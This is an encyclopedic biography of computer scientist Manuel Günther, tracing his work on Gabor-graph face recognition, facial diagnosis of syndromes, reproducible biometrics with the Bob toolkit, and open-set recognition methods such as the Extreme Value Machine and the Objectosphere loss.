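# Manuel Günther: from face recognition to open-set recognition

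## Career outline and doctoral work on face recognition in Bochum

Manuel Günther is a German computer scientist who works on automatic face recognition and on open-set recognition, which means building classifiers that label inputs from known classes and reject all others. He did his doctoral research at the Ruhr University Bochum, then held research posts in Switzerland and Colorado. In July 2020 he became Assistant Professor for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at the University of Zurich, a post he was due to leave by June 2026. His name also appears as Gunther or Guenther, mostly in American and medical publications. The dates below come from the University of Zurich's *(not so) Short Biography*.

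| Years | Place | Position or degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Technical University of Ilmenau, Germany | Diploma in computer science |
| 2004–2011 | Institut für Neuroinformatik, Ruhr University Bochum, Germany | Doctoral research |
| 2012 | Technical University of Ilmenau | Doctorate (Dr.-Ing.) |
| 2012–2015 | Idiap Research Institute, Martigny, Switzerland | Postdoctoral researcher, Biometrics Group |
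| 2015–2018 | University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), USA | Research associate, Vision and Security Technology Lab |
| Between 2018 and 2020 | trinamiX GmbH, Ludwigshafen, Germany | Industry |
| From July 2020 | University of Zurich, Switzerland | Assistant professor |

Günther wrote his thesis at the university in Bochum, under Rolf Würtz, but received his doctorate from the university in Ilmenau, where he had been a student since 1999. When Idiap announced his arrival, it dated the submission of the thesis to 2011. He received the degree in 2012, and Shaker Verlag published the thesis as a book the same year, so some citations date it to 2011 and others to 2012.

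### Verification, identification and the open set

Face recognition programs of the kind Günther worked on turn each photograph into a feature vector, an ordered list of numbers that describes the face. They compute a similarity score from two of these vectors and reject the match if the score falls below a threshold.

In verification, a program checks whether a person is who he claims to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, and one comparison is enough. In identification, the program has to find out who the person is by comparing the new face with everyone it has enrolled.

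A camera films the door of a building where three people, Anna, Ben and Carla, are enrolled. Anna walks past, and her face scores 0.82 against her own stored picture, 0.41 against Ben's and 0.37 against Carla's. Then a stranger walks past and scores 0.55, 0.48 and 0.31 against the same three pictures. A program that always picks the highest score will name Anna both times. This is closed-set recognition, in which the designer assumes that every input belongs to a class seen in training (here, that everyone who passes is enrolled). With a threshold of 0.6, the program names Anna the first time and nobody the second. This is open-set recognition, in which the program must name known people correctly and give no name to anyone else. The three enrolled people form a watchlist, a list of people to search for among faces that mostly are not on it.

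Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. At 0.5 the camera mistakes the stranger for Anna, and at 0.85 it misses Anna herself. Researchers therefore fix the rate of one kind of error and measure the other. A common choice is a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, meaning that one in a thousand comparisons between different people passes the threshold. The verification rate is then the share of pairs of images of the same person that pass.

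A false-alarm rate of 0.1% works well for verification but much less well for a watchlist, because the program compares each stranger with every name on the list. The chance of a false alarm per stranger is about 0.3% with three names, and would be about 63% with a thousand if the comparisons were independent. A program that does well at verification can therefore be useless for a watchlist, and most of Günther's later work concerns this problem. His earlier doctoral work dealt mainly with the score itself.

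### Gabor graphs

Würtz, who had a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in physics from Bochum, had been working since the early 1990s on object recognition with Gabor wavelets, filters that also serve as models of the human visual system. A Gabor wavelet is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. It measures how strongly the image around a given point resembles stripes of that width and direction. A patch of uniform grey produces no response. The response has an amplitude, which gives the strength of the pattern, and a phase, which gives the position of the stripes relative to the point. If the point moves by a few pixels, the amplitude stays stable but the phase changes quickly.

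The usual set has 40 wavelets, in five widths and eight directions. The 40 responses at one point make up a Gabor jet, which describes the texture around that point. Scaling each jet to unit length removes differences in local contrast. A Gabor graph consists of jets taken at fixed landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, with lines joining neighbouring landmarks. *Face Recognition by Elastic Bunch Graph Matching* (Wiskott, Fellous and colleagues, 1997) had already described a recognition system based on such graphs, and Günther had to improve on its method. That method stores the jets of all the training faces in a "bunch graph" and matches a new image against them, which becomes slow as the number of training faces grows.

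The replacement that Günther and Würtz (2009), in *Face Detection and Recognition Using Maximum Likelihood Classifiers on Gabor Graphs*, proposed is simple. Their graphs had 52 landmarks, so each face comes down to 52 × 40 = 2,080 amplitudes. For each amplitude they computed the mean μ and the variance σ² over the training faces and threw the individual faces away. A candidate patch of image with amplitudes a then gets the score

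S = −Σ (aᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

The score is highest, close to zero, when the patch looks like an average face. Dividing by the variance is the most useful step because it makes a small deviation lower the score much more where all faces look alike than where they differ.

The formula treats every amplitude as independent of the others. Earlier statistical methods for faces, by Moghaddam and Pentland, also modelled how features vary together, which takes many training images because 2,080 amplitudes form more than two million pairs. Günther and Würtz needed only the means and variances, and for one database they estimated these from 18 hand-labelled pictures of six people. The independence assumption is false, since neighbouring wavelets respond together, but it made the model fast to train and reduced the number of images needed.

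The program detects a face by moving the average graph across the image at various sizes and angles, first coarsely and then more finely, and keeping the position with the best score. A face twice as large needs its own means and variances. Günther and Würtz recorded responses at nine stripe widths instead of five and interpolated between them, so they didn't have to resize every training picture. Each landmark then moves separately to the nearby spot where the texture, now including phases, fits best. The landmarks move freely at first, but over several rounds the program gives more weight to the normal distances between neighbours, which pulls stray points back into place.

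Recognition uses the same statistics on a different object, the comparison of two graphs. Comparing two faces landmark by landmark yields a list of similarities x. Günther and Würtz collected such lists from pairs of pictures of the same person (I, for intrapersonal) and from pairs of different people (E, for extrapersonal), took means and variances for both, and scored a new pair by

S = Σ [ −(xᵢ − μ_I,ᵢ)² / σ²_I,ᵢ + (xᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ)² / σ²_E,ᵢ ]

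A high value means that the two pictures differ in the way pictures of one person usually do. The model learns to recognize pairs of pictures of the same person rather than particular people, so enrolling somebody new requires one stored graph and no retraining. The two researchers also remarked that the formula can identify outliers, pairs that resemble neither kind of training pair, but they did not pursue this.

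### What the method achieved

The first test used 1,000 artificial faces, for which the exact landmark positions are known. Finding the landmarks in 1,800 test images took 21 minutes, compared with seven and a half hours for bunch graph matching, and the landmarks were generally more accurate. The statistical training also raised the verification rate from 66.2% to 92.0% with the best similarity measure, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%.

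On real photographs from CAS-PEAL, a database of Chinese faces, the trained model reached 90.5% when expressions varied, against 77.0% for the same measure without training. For identification, it reached 95.9%, well ahead of the 53.7% published for eigenfaces, the classical method, and level with the best system then reported on those pictures. The comparison is loose because Günther and Würtz set harder conditions. Their program found the faces by itself, and no one in the training set appeared in the test. The test was still closed-set, meaning that everyone in the probe pictures was also enrolled, so it did not measure how the program handled strangers.

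The highest verification rate in the paper, 95.8%, came from an untrained similarity measure on pictures in which only the size of the face varied. The trained version reached 94.6%; pictures of the same person varied too little for training to help. The rate also depended on resolution, with the untrained measure falling from 95.8% on images of 120 × 160 pixels to 51.3% at 300 × 400.

The hardest data came from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, an American benchmark with fixed test rules. In Experiment 1, which compares studio portraits with each other, the method verified 72% of genuine pairs, compared with about 66% for the eigenface baseline supplied with the data. Commercial systems did better than both. In Experiment 4, which compares studio portraits with pictures taken under uncontrolled lighting, the baseline verified only 12%, and Günther and Würtz's method scored lower still.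 They suspected several causes, including that the program had failed to find some of the faces.

Günther's last work in Bochum dealt with lighting. He recalls on his Colorado web page that he found new Gabor features in Bochum that worked very well under uncontrolled illumination. These are probably the "disparity corrected" phase differences that he published with Dennis Haufe and Würtz in 2012, according to the University of Zurich's *List of Publications*. Earlier recognition measures had left out the phases, which were considered too unstable. But if a landmark is slightly misplaced, the phases of all 40 wavelets shift in a predictable way, so a program can estimate the displacement, subtract its effect and compare what remains. Günther later ported the Gabor code into Bob, Idiap's open-source toolkit.

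The thesis, *Statistical Gabor Graph Based Techniques for the Detection, Recognition, Classification, and Visualization of Human Faces*, extends the statistical model to two further tasks, classification and visualization. Classification covers attributes such as lighting conditions and facial expressions. Visualization turns a graph back into a picture. Günther, Böhringer and colleagues (2015) later showed that a face rebuilt from an average graph looks much better than an average of the photographs. They wanted such pictures partly for medicine, to see which facial features a syndrome changes.

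### Diagnosis from photographs

Many genetic syndromes alter the face, so a program that sorts faces by expression may also be able to sort them by syndrome. Würtz had taken part in an early attempt in 2003. According to the 2023 review *Computer aided diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, that attempt used 55 images covering five syndromes. In Bochum, Günther set up a system for sorting faces by syndrome and wrote a graphical interface, FIDA (Facial Image Diagnostic Aid), so that doctors could use it.

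*Automated syndrome detection in a set of clinical facial photographs* (Boehringer, Guenther and colleagues, 2011) tested how well this worked outside a study. The team trained classifiers on 202 people who each had one of 14 syndromes. On the study data, the classifiers identified the correct syndrome in 60% of cases, 8.5 times the rate of random choice. On 91 patients photographed in ordinary clinical practice, the more important test for a diagnostic aid, accuracy was 21%, three times the random rate. The team made an average face for each syndrome in both groups, found that the groups looked quite different, and concluded that the training data had to become broader.

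Acromegaly, a disease in which excess growth hormone enlarges the jaw, nose and brow, is an easier target because the program has only two answers to choose from. Earlier detection would be useful, since doctors on average recognise the disease six to ten years after it begins. The physician Harald Schneider, with Günther and Würtz among his co-authors, published a first study in 2011. In *Optimierung der Gesichtsklassifikation bei der Erkennung von Akromegalie*, Frohner, Würtz and colleagues (2013) report that the program in that study correctly classified 71% of 57 patients and 89% of 59 controls, which they describe as better than specialists managed. When they redrew the graph to fit the disease, the program recognised all 13 patients in a second sample, compared with 12 with the old graph.

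These results do not amount to a screening test, because acromegaly is rare. *Detection of Acromegaly From Facial Images Using Machine Learning* (Vouzouneraki, Ylipää and colleagues, 2025) cites an incidence of four adults per million a year. In the general population, a program that wrongly flags 11% of people without the disease would produce almost only false alarms. The choice of controls also matters, as work on Cushing's syndrome (an excess of the hormone cortisol) showed. In *Automatic Face Classification of Cushing’s Syndrome in Women* (2013), which Günther co-authored, Kosilek, Schopohl and colleagues correctly classified 85% of 20 patients and 95% of 40 controls with FIDA. They acknowledged that they had not matched the two groups for body weight. *Toward a Diagnostic Score in Cushing's Syndrome* describes a later study with 82 patients and 98 controls matched for age, sex and body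 mass index. Doctors had initially suspected the disease in all of the controls. Image analysis recognised 57% of the female patients and 46% of the male ones.

Deep neural networks, which learn their features from data, have since replaced hand-designed features like the Gabor jet in this field. *DeepGestalt* (2018) drew on more than 26,000 patient cases and covers hundreds of syndromes. For acromegaly, Vouzouneraki and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had trained on 20 million face images. Their model matched the overall accuracy of 12 experienced endocrinologists and identified more of the patients, 82% against 66%. Günther also switched to deep networks in Colorado, though his web page there still had a line saying he was "not convinced" they were the best choice, at least "as they are currently used".

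## Reproducible biometrics and the Bob toolkit at Idiap

Between Bochum and Colorado, Günther spent three years in the Biometrics Group of the Idiap Research Institute, where Sébastien Marcel supervised him. Biometrics is the recognition of people by traits such as the face, voice or fingerprints. Researchers had already published many face recognition methods, but it was hard to tell which worked best. Most of Günther's work at Idiap dealt with that problem.

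His and Marcel's answer was reproducible research. Günther, El Shafey and Marcel (2016), in *Face Recognition in Challenging Environments*, define a reproducible paper as one that comes with a full description of the work, the source code, the data, and instructions for running the code on the data. Anyone who has all four can rerun the experiment, check the numbers, and then change one part of the experiment. New work can then start from the state of the art instead of from a guess at what somebody else did. They also gave a selfish reason for sharing. In one image-processing journal, papers with source code had on average seven times as many citations as papers without. This is only a correlation, and strong research groups may share code more often.

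### Why published scores were hard to compare

A recognition rate depends on much more than the recognition method. In *An Open Source Framework for Standardized Comparisons of Face Recognition Algorithms*, Günther, Wallace and Marcel (2012) listed other factors that varied between papers. Many image databases came without strict rules about which pictures to use for training and which for testing. Some existing rules put the same people in both, which is unrealistic because nobody retrains a system each time a new person enrols. Researchers often tested on only a few databases and published the results in which their own method did best. Many also left out settings that others would need to repeat the work.

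Differences in image preparation also caused confusion. Each researcher had a preferred image size and correction for uneven lighting, but the best correction depended on the recognition method. Survey articles could not account for these differences because they copied their numbers from the original papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial programs under equal conditions, but the vendors usually kept their methods secret, so other researchers could not build on the best ones.

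The 2012 paper shows how testing on a single database can make either of two methods look best. On a difficult set of frontal photographs, LDA-IR, a colour-based method from Colorado State University, verified 41.8% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. The next best method, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), verified 22.5%. On another database, BANCA, ISV came first of four methods with an error rate of 10.9%, and LDA-IR came last with 27.2%. Günther and colleagues pointed out that even this comparison was not neutral, because the developers of LDA-IR had tuned it to the first database and ISV had been developed on BANCA.

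### Bob and its biometric packages

*Bob* (Anjos, El Shafey and colleagues, 2012) introduced a free, open-source library of the same name for signal processing and machine learning. Günther wrote the paper with André Anjos, who was first author, Laurent El Shafey, Roy Wallace, Chris McCool and Marcel. Researchers write their experiments in Python, which suits quick trials, while calculations that would be slow in Python run in C++. Libraries such as OpenCV and scikit-learn already offered many algorithms, but according to Anjos and colleagues, none covered a whole experiment, from the rules of the database to the final error plot.

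Günther developed the packages that do this for face recognition. The first version was called facereclib, and Bob's later biometric packages grew out of it. One experiment in the 2012 framework paper, a test of Gabor graphs on BANCA, shows how the software works.

The researcher first chooses a database and one of its protocols. A protocol is a fixed list that assigns each picture to training, enrolment or use as a probe. A probe is a new picture to compare with the enrolled people. The BANCA protocol reserves 30 people for training and 26 each for development and evaluation. The program converts each picture to grey, scales it to 64 × 80 pixels with the eyes in fixed positions, and evens out the lighting. It then extracts the features, which here are 80 Gabor jets on a regular grid. To enrol a person, it stores the graphs from five pictures. It compares each probe with all five and keeps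 the highest similarity.

The program sets the threshold for the scores using only the development group. It chooses the value at which the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate (the share of genuine comparisons that fail). For the Gabor graphs, both rates were 11.7% at that threshold. The program then applies the same threshold to the 26 people in the evaluation group and averages their two error rates. This average, the half total error rate, was 12.4%. Choosing the threshold on the evaluation group itself would usually give a lower error rate, but installers of a real system can't do that because they don't yet know the people it will be used on.

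The framework fixes the protocol and how errors are calculated, but researchers can change everything else. They can replace the lighting correction, the features or the comparison method with new code without changing the other parts, and they can switch to another database with one command-line option. Günther and colleagues designed, ran and evaluated all the experiments in their paper in three days.

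### The 2013 evaluation on mobile phones

A shared protocol also lets researchers compare programs whose owners don't want to publish them. *The 2013 Face Recognition Evaluation in Mobile Environment* (Günther, Costa-Pazo and colleagues, 2013) describes a competition of this kind that Günther chaired in 2013. The competition used MOBIO, a database of 152 people talking into phones and laptops, recorded at six sites in five countries. The light, expression and angle of the face vary, and sometimes part of the face is outside the picture.

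Eight institutions took part. They first received labelled phone pictures of 50 people for training and 42 for development. Later they received pictures of 58 other people, with the file names of the probes scrambled so that nobody could tune a program to the answers. They sent their similarity scores to Idiap, which calculated the errors separately for men and women.

Elie Khoury led the paper on a parallel competition for speaker recognition, which used the voices from the same recordings. Khoury, Günther and colleagues then combined the two sets of results in *On the Improvements of Uni-modal and Bi-modal Fusions of Speaker and Face* (2013). The table gives half total error rates on the evaluation group.

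| System | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Idiap's simple baseline for faces | 17.1% | 20.9% |
| Idiap's Gabor phase method | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| University of Campinas and Harvard, neural network | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| University of Ljubljana and Alpineon, many face systems combined | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| All nine face systems combined | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Best speaker system | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| All 12 speaker systems combined | 4.6% | 6.9% |
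| All face and speaker systems combined | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The neural network was the best face recognition system that did not combine several others, and for men it also beat the combined systems. It was the only entry that learned its features from data. Günther's Gabor phase method, from the end of his time in Bochum, ranked in the middle.

The entry from Ljubljana shows why the evaluation group has to stay hidden. Its error rate for men was 1.7% on the development group and more than four times as high on the evaluation group. Günther and colleagues suspected that its makers had tuned it too closely to the development data. The entry also needed more memory than a phone had.

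To combine systems, Khoury and colleagues added up their scores with a weight for each:

h = β₀ + β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + … 

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the scores from the separate systems for one comparison, and logistic regression finds the weights β on the development data. The largest gain came from adding one speaker system to one face system. A speaker system probably helps more than another face system because bad light harms every face system but doesn't affect the voice. After about ten systems, adding more no longer improved the result on the development group, where the full combination had an error of 0.16%. The final rates are less certain than they look, since the evaluation group had only 58 people.

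The competition was at best a partial success in reproducibility. All the results were comparable, but only one participant, Idiap, released its source code. The conditions were also easier than those on a real phone, because every entry relied on eye positions marked by hand and the enrolment and test pictures came from the same type of phone. Khoury, El Shafey and colleagues (2014), including Günther, therefore wrote three new protocols for MOBIO in which people enrol on a laptop and later identify themselves on a phone.

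### The survey of difficult conditions

Günther, El Shafey and Marcel ran the experiments for their survey in 2014, but the book containing it came out in 2016. They compared four open-source methods with one commercial program whose maker wished to remain anonymous. They used the BANCA database to tune the three methods implemented in Bob, then kept the same settings for the other databases so that no method could gain from being retuned.

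ISV did best among the open-source methods in most tests. It describes a face by the statistical distribution of many small image blocks. It then estimates how much of a picture is due to the conditions when it was taken, such as the lighting or expression, and removes that part before comparing. One test run with ISV took five and a half hours, compared with under three minutes for Gabor graphs.

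Gabor methods worked well in difficult lighting but failed when people wore sunglasses. The commercial program did worse with scarves than with sunglasses. Earlier research had found that the eyes carry most of the information about identity, but these results suggest that which part of the face matters most depends on the program. No method could recognise faces turned more than 60 degrees from the camera.

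The commercial program performed best on most of the tests, and Günther and colleagues concluded that academic research still lagged behind industry. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs from the internet, it correctly classified 80.6% of pairs as showing the same person or different people. ISV reached 74.7%, and the best result the survey took from the database's website was 95.9%. Part of the gap between the survey's own results and 95.9% comes from its rules, since it used no outside training data and set its thresholds on separate people, which the database's own protocol does not require.

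The insistence on reproducibility kept deep neural networks out of the survey. They were already the newest trend, but most were proprietary and their training data was not public. Within a year or so they were the state of the art, so the survey compared methods that were about to become obsolete.

### Eight years later

By 2022 several good networks were freely available, and Günther could repeat the comparison with them. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022), de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues tested four networks and the old winner, ISV, on six databases. Tiago de Freitas Pereira, who had entered the 2013 competition for the Brazilian institute CPqD, was now at Idiap. The other main contributors were Marcel and members of Günther's group in Zurich. The two groups published a study of demographic fairness together in 2024.

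The new study used a stricter test. It set the threshold at a false acceptance rate of 0.1% on the development data, rather than balancing the two kinds of error, and used one threshold for all variants of a condition, such as all angles of the face. The earlier survey had chosen a separate threshold for each variant. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues now called this a mistake, because the angle of a face is not known in advance. When they deliberately used separate thresholds, the error rates fell sharply.

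The strict threshold also made ISV look much worse. The 2016 survey had praised it for coping with extreme expressions, but in the new test it rejected 59% of genuine pictures of screaming faces. The best network, ArcFace, rejected about 1%. ArcFace also had almost no trouble with sunglasses and scarves, although its designers had not trained it specifically for either. On the MOBIO phone pictures, false rejections fell from around 40% with ISV to below 0.2% with the three best networks.

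ArcFace still had difficulty in other conditions. It rejected about 35% of genuine pictures in full profile and about 65% of those from distant surveillance cameras, in which the face is only about 20 pixels high. The worst results came from the watchlist test, which had 1,170 enrolled people and 1,759 unknown probes. In the closed-set case, where the program could always name the most similar person, ArcFace was right about 90% of the time. When it was allowed a false alarm for only one stranger in a thousand, it correctly named about 35% of the enrolled people. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers set the threshold for this test using the test data, as is standard. They judged the result far from practical for surveillance cameras. Günther had by then been running open-set face challenges since his years in Colorado.

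Some of the materials needed to repeat the work had also quickly become unavailable. The makers of ArcFace had withdrawn the trained network that the study used, and some of the databases were no longer public. Neither the ArcFace paper nor its code explained clearly how to align a face before giving it to the network, so the team had to work this out from six sample pictures and by trial and error. Another network, AttentionNet, rejected nearly every face turned more than 45 degrees. The team thought better alignment would improve its results, so this failure may be weak evidence against the network itself. Where the team could not share the data, it published the similarity scores, which let others recalculate the error rates but not rerun the recognition.

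In *Continuously Reproducing Toolchains in Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning Experiments*, Anjos, Günther and colleagues (2017) blamed the shortage of reproducible results mainly on the complexity of the software, which is hard to install and maintain. Idiap still offers Bob for installation and develops it mainly on the code-sharing platform GitLab, where Idiap's *bob.paper.8years* holds the code for the 2022 study.

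## Learning to reject unknown inputs in Colorado Springs

In 2015 Günther joined the Vision and Security Technology (VAST) Lab at UCCS, where his supervisor was Terrance Boult, who had been working on open-set recognition for several years. Günther's post was part of Janus, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to fund face recognition in uncontrolled photographs and videos. On his lab page Günther wrote that he used deep neural networks "as almost every researcher does nowadays", despite his doubts about them. He gave no reasons for the doubts, but much of his work in Colorado dealt with one weakness of these networks, which is that a standard classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on.

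He also helped build two networks that recognise facial attributes such as bushy eyebrows. MOON (2016) corrects for attributes that are rare in the training data, and AFFACT (2017) handles badly aligned faces. He, Andras Rozsa and Boult also studied adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, and ways to make networks more resistant to them.

### Why softmax cannot express "none of these"

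A deep network converts an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called the deep feature, F. The final layer holds a list of weights W for each known class. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each class a raw score, the logit:

l_c = W_c · F

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

S_c = e^(l_c) / Σ e^(l_k), summed over all known classes k

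If a network with four classes gives an input the logits 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first class gets a softmax score of 0.95. Logits of 24, 20, 20 and 20 give the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An input that barely resembles any of the classes can therefore get as high a score as a perfect example. The four scores also have to add up to one, even when the input belongs to none of the classes.

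A threshold on the softmax score helps only if the scores of unknown inputs are spread evenly over the classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. Their network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball, for example. Their remedy, OpenMax, uses the whole list of logits as a profile. A picture of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for hammerheads, other sharks and whales, but not for birds. OpenMax stores the average profile of each class, measures how far a new input lies from it, and moves part of the score to an extra class called "unknown" if the distance is unusually large. An unknown fish that looks like a known shark can still be mistaken for it, so Bendale and Boult also kept a threshold.

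Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, applied a similar idea to single training examples. Boult was again one of the researchers. For each example, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) takes half the distance to each of the nearest examples from other classes. It then fits a Weibull distribution, the curve that statistical theory prescribes for such smallest values. The probability that a new input at distance d belongs with the example is

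Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

where λ and κ come from the fit. With λ = 0.4 and κ = 4, the probability is 94% at a distance of 0.2, 37% at 0.4 and below 1% at 0.6. If other classes lie close by, λ is smaller and the probability falls sooner. An input far from every example gets a probability near zero for all classes, and the program rejects it.

### Strangers among the celebrities

Günther tried the EVM on faces. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, wanted to correct what they called a widespread misconception, namely that a threshold on verification scores is a good solution to the watchlist problem. They divided the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild into three groups:

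- The 602 people with more than three pictures formed the watchlist.
- The 1,070 people with two or three pictures served as known unknowns, whom the program sees in training and must learn to ignore. At an airport these would be the staff who pass the camera every day.
- The 4,069 people with a single picture served as unknown unknowns, who appear only in the test. At an airport these would be the passengers.

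The team took deep features from VGG Face, a freely available network, and compared three ways of scoring them: cosine similarity, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and the EVM. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two features and needs no training. LDA first transforms the features so that pictures of one person lie close together and those of different people far apart, treating all the known unknowns as one class.

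When everyone in the test was on the watchlist, the methods hardly differed, and the best one identified 96% of faces correctly. With known unknowns in the test, cosine similarity lost much of its performance at low false alarm rates, but LDA and the EVM did not. With unknown unknowns, LDA's performance also dropped sharply. According to the team, LDA had grouped the strangers from training in one place, but new strangers landed elsewhere, closer to people on the watchlist. The EVM did best at low false alarm rates, but LDA outperformed it at higher ones.

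Even the EVM identified only about 60% of the people on the watchlist when it raised a false alarm for one stranger in a hundred. At an airport camera that sees 100 people a minute, this would mean about one false alarm every minute, while 40% of the wanted people walked past undetected. Günther and colleagues acknowledged that the EVM's lead over LDA was also uncertain, because there were too few strangers to measure very low false alarm rates reliably. They also tuned the methods on the test data, but the settings made little difference. The EVM's advantage over cosine similarity was clearer.

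### The campus challenges

Faces are much easier to recognise in press photographs of celebrities than in surveillance pictures. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) used pictures from a camera that filmed a pavement at UCCS from 100 to 150 metres away, on 20 days in 2012 and 2013. The collection, UnConstrained College Students, contains more than 70,000 faces, many of them blurred, turned away or hidden behind branches and winter hats.

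The students did not know they were being recorded. In *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), Kasım, Boult and colleagues responded to later criticism of the collection by removing file information that revealed details of how it was made and noting that an ethics board had approved it.

Participants received 23,349 labelled faces for training, including those of 1,085 known people. In the test they had to find every face and either name it or call it unknown. A program made a false identification if it named a stranger or a piece of background that the face detector had mistaken for a face. The table shows how many of the 12,636 test faces of known people each team named correctly for a given number of false identifications.

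| False identifications allowed | UCCS (EVM) | University of Surrey | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 42 | 58 |
| 100 | 312 | 222 | 306 |
| 1,000 | 2,892 | 2,400 | 750 |
| 10,000 | 6,858 | 10,376 | 7,834 |
| No limit | 6,858 | 11,276 | 8,921 |

With no limit on false identifications, Surrey's program named 89% of the known faces, which impressed the organisers, but it made more than 30,000 false identifications. With 1,000 allowed, the best program, from Günther's own lab, named 23%. That program also rejected almost all the background regions, whereas Surrey's named every one of them when the threshold was low.

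Some of the false identifications were correct. The people who labelled the pictures had missed many known faces, so Günther and colleagues relabelled a face whenever all three programs gave it the same new name. This changed the labels of 2,676 test faces, and the best two programs then named about half of the known faces at 1,000 false identifications. The correction is somewhat circular because it treats the programs' agreement as the truth, although a check of about 100 such faces in the validation data found only one error. Even after the correction, when the test picture was taken on a different day from the training pictures, every program still named fewer than 20% of the known faces at 1,000 false identifications and fewer than 3% at 100.

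A second challenge on the same collection followed in 2018. Looking back on both, Kasım and colleagues considered the results for face detection and closed-set recognition satisfactory but the open-set problem unsolved. They also thought the organisers had made the tests too easy by drawing the enrolment and test pictures at random from the same set, because programs then often compared pictures taken under the same conditions.

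### Training a network on what it should ignore

OpenMax is a post-processing method that uses the outputs of a trained network without retraining it. The EVM likewise uses deep features without changing them. Neither method can separate a stranger from an enrolled person if their features coincide. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) therefore changed the training itself in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. "Agnostophobia" means fear of the unknown. The first author, Akshay Raj Dhamija, was a colleague of Günther's at the VAST lab.

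They began with a small network for classifying handwritten digits whose deep feature has only two numbers, so that they could plot it. When they gave the network characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali, most got a high softmax score for some digit. But their features had an average length (distance from the plot's origin) of 32, compared with 95 for the digits.

The usual way to teach a network about unwanted inputs is to add a background class. The designer collects negatives (examples of known unknowns) and trains the network to put them all in this class. Object detectors commonly work this way. The method relies on the negatives being representative of all other inputs the network will receive, which is unlikely because the range of possible unknowns is practically unlimited. It also forces all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space, even those that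 resemble a known class. LDA had much the same problem with faces.

Dhamija and colleagues used negatives but left out the extra class. They trained the network to give a negative the same score for every known class. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and their entropic open-set loss is

J_E = −log S_c, for a known example of class c

J_E = −(1/C) Σ log S_k, for a negative, summed over all C known classes

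The first line is the ordinary softmax loss. With four classes, a negative that gets a score of 0.25 for each has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39, the lowest possible. If the network gives the same negative scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss is 3.46. Training therefore pushes each negative's scores towards equality, and a threshold can then reject it.

The network can achieve this through the deep feature F. If F consists only of zeros, every logit W_c · F is also zero, provided that the final layer adds no constants. All softmax scores are then equal, which minimizes the loss for a negative. A short feature also helps. For example, if a feature with logits of 5, 1, 1 and 1 shrinks to a tenth of its length, the logits become 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the top score falls from 0.95 to 0.33.

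Zero is not the only solution, however. A long feature can also produce equal logits if it points in the right direction, but a small change in that direction may then make one class stand out. To rule this out, Dhamija and colleagues added a term for the length of the feature, written ‖F‖, and called the result the Objectosphere loss:

J_R = J_E + λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)², for a known example

J_R = J_E + λ · ‖F‖², for a negative

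Here ξ is the minimum feature length for known examples, and λ (unrelated to the λ of the EVM) sets the weight of the new term. With ξ = 50, a known example of length 40 adds 100λ to the loss and one of length 60 adds nothing. A negative adds nothing only if its feature is zero, so the zero vector is now the only minimum for negatives. In the digit experiment, the average length for Devanagari characters fell to 2, compared with 77 for digits. The proof covers only the negatives used in training, so experiments are needed to test whether new kinds of unknown inputs also end up near zero.

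### The OSCR curve and the results of 2018

To measure success, Dhamija and colleagues adapted a curve from open-set face recognition and named it the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) curve. For each threshold θ it combines two numbers:

- The correct classification rate is the share of known inputs whose correct class has the highest score, with that score above θ.
- The false positive rate is the share of unknown inputs for which some known class scores at least θ.

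The curve plots the first rate against the second. At the lowest threshold, the correct classification rate equals ordinary closed-set accuracy. The two rates are calculated from separate groups of inputs, so adding more unknown inputs of the same kind does not change the relationship between them. Rescaling the scores does not change the curve either, whereas in an older plot of accuracy against confidence, squaring all of a method's scores could make it look better.

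The table gives correct classification rates at a false positive rate of 0.001. In the first three rows, the known classes were digits and the negatives were Latin letters. In the last two, the known classes were ten kinds of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, and the negatives were half of the categories in CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs.

| Unknown inputs | Softmax | Background class | Entropic open-set | Objectosphere |
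|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Letters in varied typefaces (NotMNIST) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The large gains with Devanagari depended on the strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1, plain softmax already reached 0.90 and Objectosphere 0.98. The strict setting matters more for a watchlist, but performance there is harder to measure because it allows only ten false positives among the 10,032 Devanagari characters.

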